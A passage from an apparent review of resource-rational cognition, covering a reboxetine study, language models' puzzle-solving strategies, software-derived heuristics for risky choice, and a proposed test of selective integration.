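The size of reboxetine's effect is uncertain. The raw difference from the placebo group was 1.5 percentage points, but it rose to 3.3 after Chung and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and cortisol, a stress hormone. Because reboxetine raises cortisol, they adjusted for it to isolate the effect of attention. But adjusting for something the drug changes can introduce bias, so the raw difference is the safer figure. They registered the study in advance but did not commit to an exact list of measures, and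 one of their six measures of rationality showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

The study supports the idea that limited attention causes some inconsistency, but not that inconsistency helps. Choosing a plainly worse lottery is a loss for anyone, and a drug that reduced simple carelessness would have produced the same results. To test whether violating a norm of rationality can help, researchers need a task in which the best feasible policy violates one.

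Language models are convenient subjects for these tests because many of them write out their reasoning, and an experimenter can limit its length. Ning limited the simulated buyer's reasoning in this way. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, instead let models reason freely and varied the problem's difficulty. Their puzzles work like a panel of switches, two of which control a lamp. The model is given the rule, such as "the lamp lights only if both switches are on", and records of which switches were on and whether the lamp lit. It has to find the two switches that control the lamp.

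One method is to check each pair of switches against all the records, which means remembering only one pair at a time. The other is to go through the records one at a time, crossing off the pairs each rules out, which means keeping track of all the pairs that remain. There are three pairs with three switches, and 120 with 16. Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 such puzzles to two models from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. With few switches, the models mostly checked pairs. As the number of switches grew, they increasingly crossed off pairs instead. Another language model classified the methods, and it agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample of 100.

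The models also wrote more when there were more switches or records. When they had to answer without reasoning, their accuracy soon collapsed. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models learned to use resources rationally without being rewarded for saving effort.

Hu and colleagues' explanation for one result is doubtful. The models crossed off pairs much less often when the lamp lit only if exactly one of the two switches was on, and the Qwen models almost never did. They argue that each record rules out fewer pairs under this rule. With eight of 16 switches on, a lit lamp does rule out fewer, leaving 64 possible pairs under the "exactly one" rule and 28 under the "both" rule. But an unlit lamp leaves 56 and 92, respectively. On average, the "exactly one" rule leaves about 60 pairs and the "both" rule about 77, so crossing off should work better under "exactly one". The models may have avoided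 it for another reason, such as difficulty keeping the list in order.

The models could have learned to change methods by imitating people who solve puzzles sensibly. A stricter test would cap the models' reasoning at several lengths, calculate the best method for each, and check whether the models switch methods when the best one changes.

### Letting software find the best shortcut

Working out the best policy can be the hardest step, because there are often far too many policies to compare by hand. Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) used software to do this in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*. The task was to choose between six gambles, each with four possible outcomes. The probabilities were visible, but the 24 payoffs were hidden, and in most versions there was a fee for revealing each one.

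The software treats thinking as a game. At each turn it can either pay a fee to reveal a number or stop and take the gamble that looks best. Its score is its winnings minus the fees, and it improves its policy by playing many simulated rounds.

A simpler version shows how a shortcut emerges. Suppose you have found a gamble worth 60 points, and every other gamble is equally likely to be worth 40 or 80. Revealing one gives you 80 half the time and otherwise leaves you with 60, so you gain 10 points on average. If the fee for revealing a gamble is 5 points, you should reveal another. If your gamble were already worth 75, you would gain only 2.5 points on average, so you should stop. The break-even point is 70, which is an aspiration level like Simon's, except that it follows from the fee. If the fee fell to 1 point, the aspiration level would rise to 78.

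The full problem is harder because one number can change the value of revealing the next. The software estimates the value of each look by combining two easier quantities: the gain if it had to choose immediately afterwards, and the gain from knowing everything. It found four main strategies:

- Reveal the payoff of the most likely outcome for every gamble, and take the highest. This is a version of take-the-best.
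- Reveal nearly everything and add it up.
- Go through the payoffs for the most likely outcome, and stop at the first one that is good enough.
- Start in the same way, then check the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles.

The last two strategies were new to researchers. Krueger and colleagues then tested 2,368 people in 50 versions of the task, with different fees, stakes and probabilities. People used all four strategies, and sometimes gambled at random.

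People mostly changed strategy in the direction the software predicted. When the stakes rose, they used the good-enough rule less often and checked a second outcome more often. When one outcome was much likelier than the rest, they used take-the-best more. When the fee rose from 1 point to 8, they moved towards the good-enough rule, which reveals the least information. The software derived its policies from the task alone, so these matches are good evidence that people adapt. But the comparison of how often people used each strategy excludes rounds in which they gambled at random or clicked in some other pattern.

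People did much worse than the software overall. They revealed 3.8 fewer numbers per round on average and earned only 57% as many points. Krueger and colleagues divided the gap into four parts:

| Source of the gap | Share |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong strategy for the round | 63.0% |
| Hidden costs, such as the effort of clicking and reading | 23.0% |
| Using the right strategy badly | 7.2% |
| Not choosing the best gamble given the numbers revealed | 6.8% |

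More than half of the first part came from rounds in which people gambled at random when they should have looked at something first. Krueger and colleagues estimated the hidden costs by raising the software's fee until it revealed as few numbers as people did. They chose this cost after the fact, as the critics feared, but it explains less than a quarter of the gap. So people seem to adapt their shortcuts in sensible directions while still making many avoidable mistakes. Matteo Colombo's commentary on resource rationality pointed out that the theory doesn't specify how close to the best policy people must come to count as rational. Without a threshold set in advance, either side can cite a score of 57% as support.

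### A full test of selective integration

Selective integration, which discounts the lower of each pair of values, is a good candidate for a complete test. It breaks transitivity, and its supposed benefit depends on late noise, which researchers could change. The original experiments didn't change the noise, and Tsetsos and colleagues estimated both it and the discount from the same choices.

A better experiment could use 300 people. Each person watches two streams of 12 bars and picks the one with the higher average. The bars vary at random around 100 in the better stream and 95 in the worse one, with a standard deviation of 10. Everyone makes 200 choices while remembering two digits and 200 while remembering seven. A correct choice earns 10 cents and correct recall earns 5 cents, so people lose money if their way of judging the bars takes attention away from the digits.

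The researchers assign people at random to three groups of 100, which all practise for the same length of time:

- The untaught group learns only whether each practice answer was right.
- The full-count group learns to give both bars in each pair their full weight.
- The halving group learns to count the lower bar at half its height.

Experimenters should include all participants in the analysis, because leaving out poor learners, as Bobadilla-Suarez and Love did, can make a rule look easier than it is.

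Before the main task, the researchers measure late noise separately. Each person watches a single stream under each memory load and estimates its average. There is no second stream, so there is no lower value to discount. The errors that remain, after allowing for errors in judging single bars, are late noise. Suppose it is 5 at each step with two digits and 15 with seven. The model of selective integration, without fading, then gives these accuracies:

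| Method | Two digits | Seven digits |
|---|---|---|
| Count both bars in full | 86% | 75% |
| Halve the lower bar | 86% | 84% |
| Best possible discount | 87% (a discount of about 0.1) | 84% (a discount of about 0.7) |

Extra trials show how much people actually discount. In these, the two streams contain the same heights in different orders, but one has the taller bar more often. The researchers write down what each explanation predicts before they collect any data:

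| Explanation | Untaught group's discount as the load rises | Untaught group's earnings with seven digits, compared with the full-count group |
|---|---|---|
| People discount because it pays | Rises | Higher |
| Discounting is a fixed habit that happens to pay | Stays the same | Higher |
| Discounting is a plain error | Could go either way | The same or lower |
| People don't discount, and load only makes them noisier | Stays near zero | The same |

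Discounting could be an error even if the simulation is right about late noise, because people who count both bars in full might protect themselves by turning up both values equally. If people don't discount much on their own, the halving group would show whether they would gain by doing so.

The researchers also fit each person's discount to the first half of the choices and use it to predict the second half. They do the same with a rule that compresses or exaggerates differences between values, which best described most people in Mezzadri and Woodford's experiment. If that rule predicts better, people are doing something other than selective integration, even if that rule also helps them choose well.

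If people discount by the best amount, the untaught group should be about nine percentage points more accurate than the full-count group when remembering seven digits, which is worth $1.80 over 200 choices. The untaught group would lose that gain if it failed to recall the digits 36 more times than the full-count group. If accuracy varies between people by about seven points, 100 people per group would measure the difference to within about two points either way.

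The claim fails for this task if the full-count group earns at least as much in total as the untaught group with seven digits, provided that two checks succeed. The extra digits must have raised late noise in the single-stream task, and the full-count group must have stopped discounting in the extra trials. If both checks succeed, the claim can't be defended by proposing that the demands on attention reduce earnings by more, because total earnings already include that loss.
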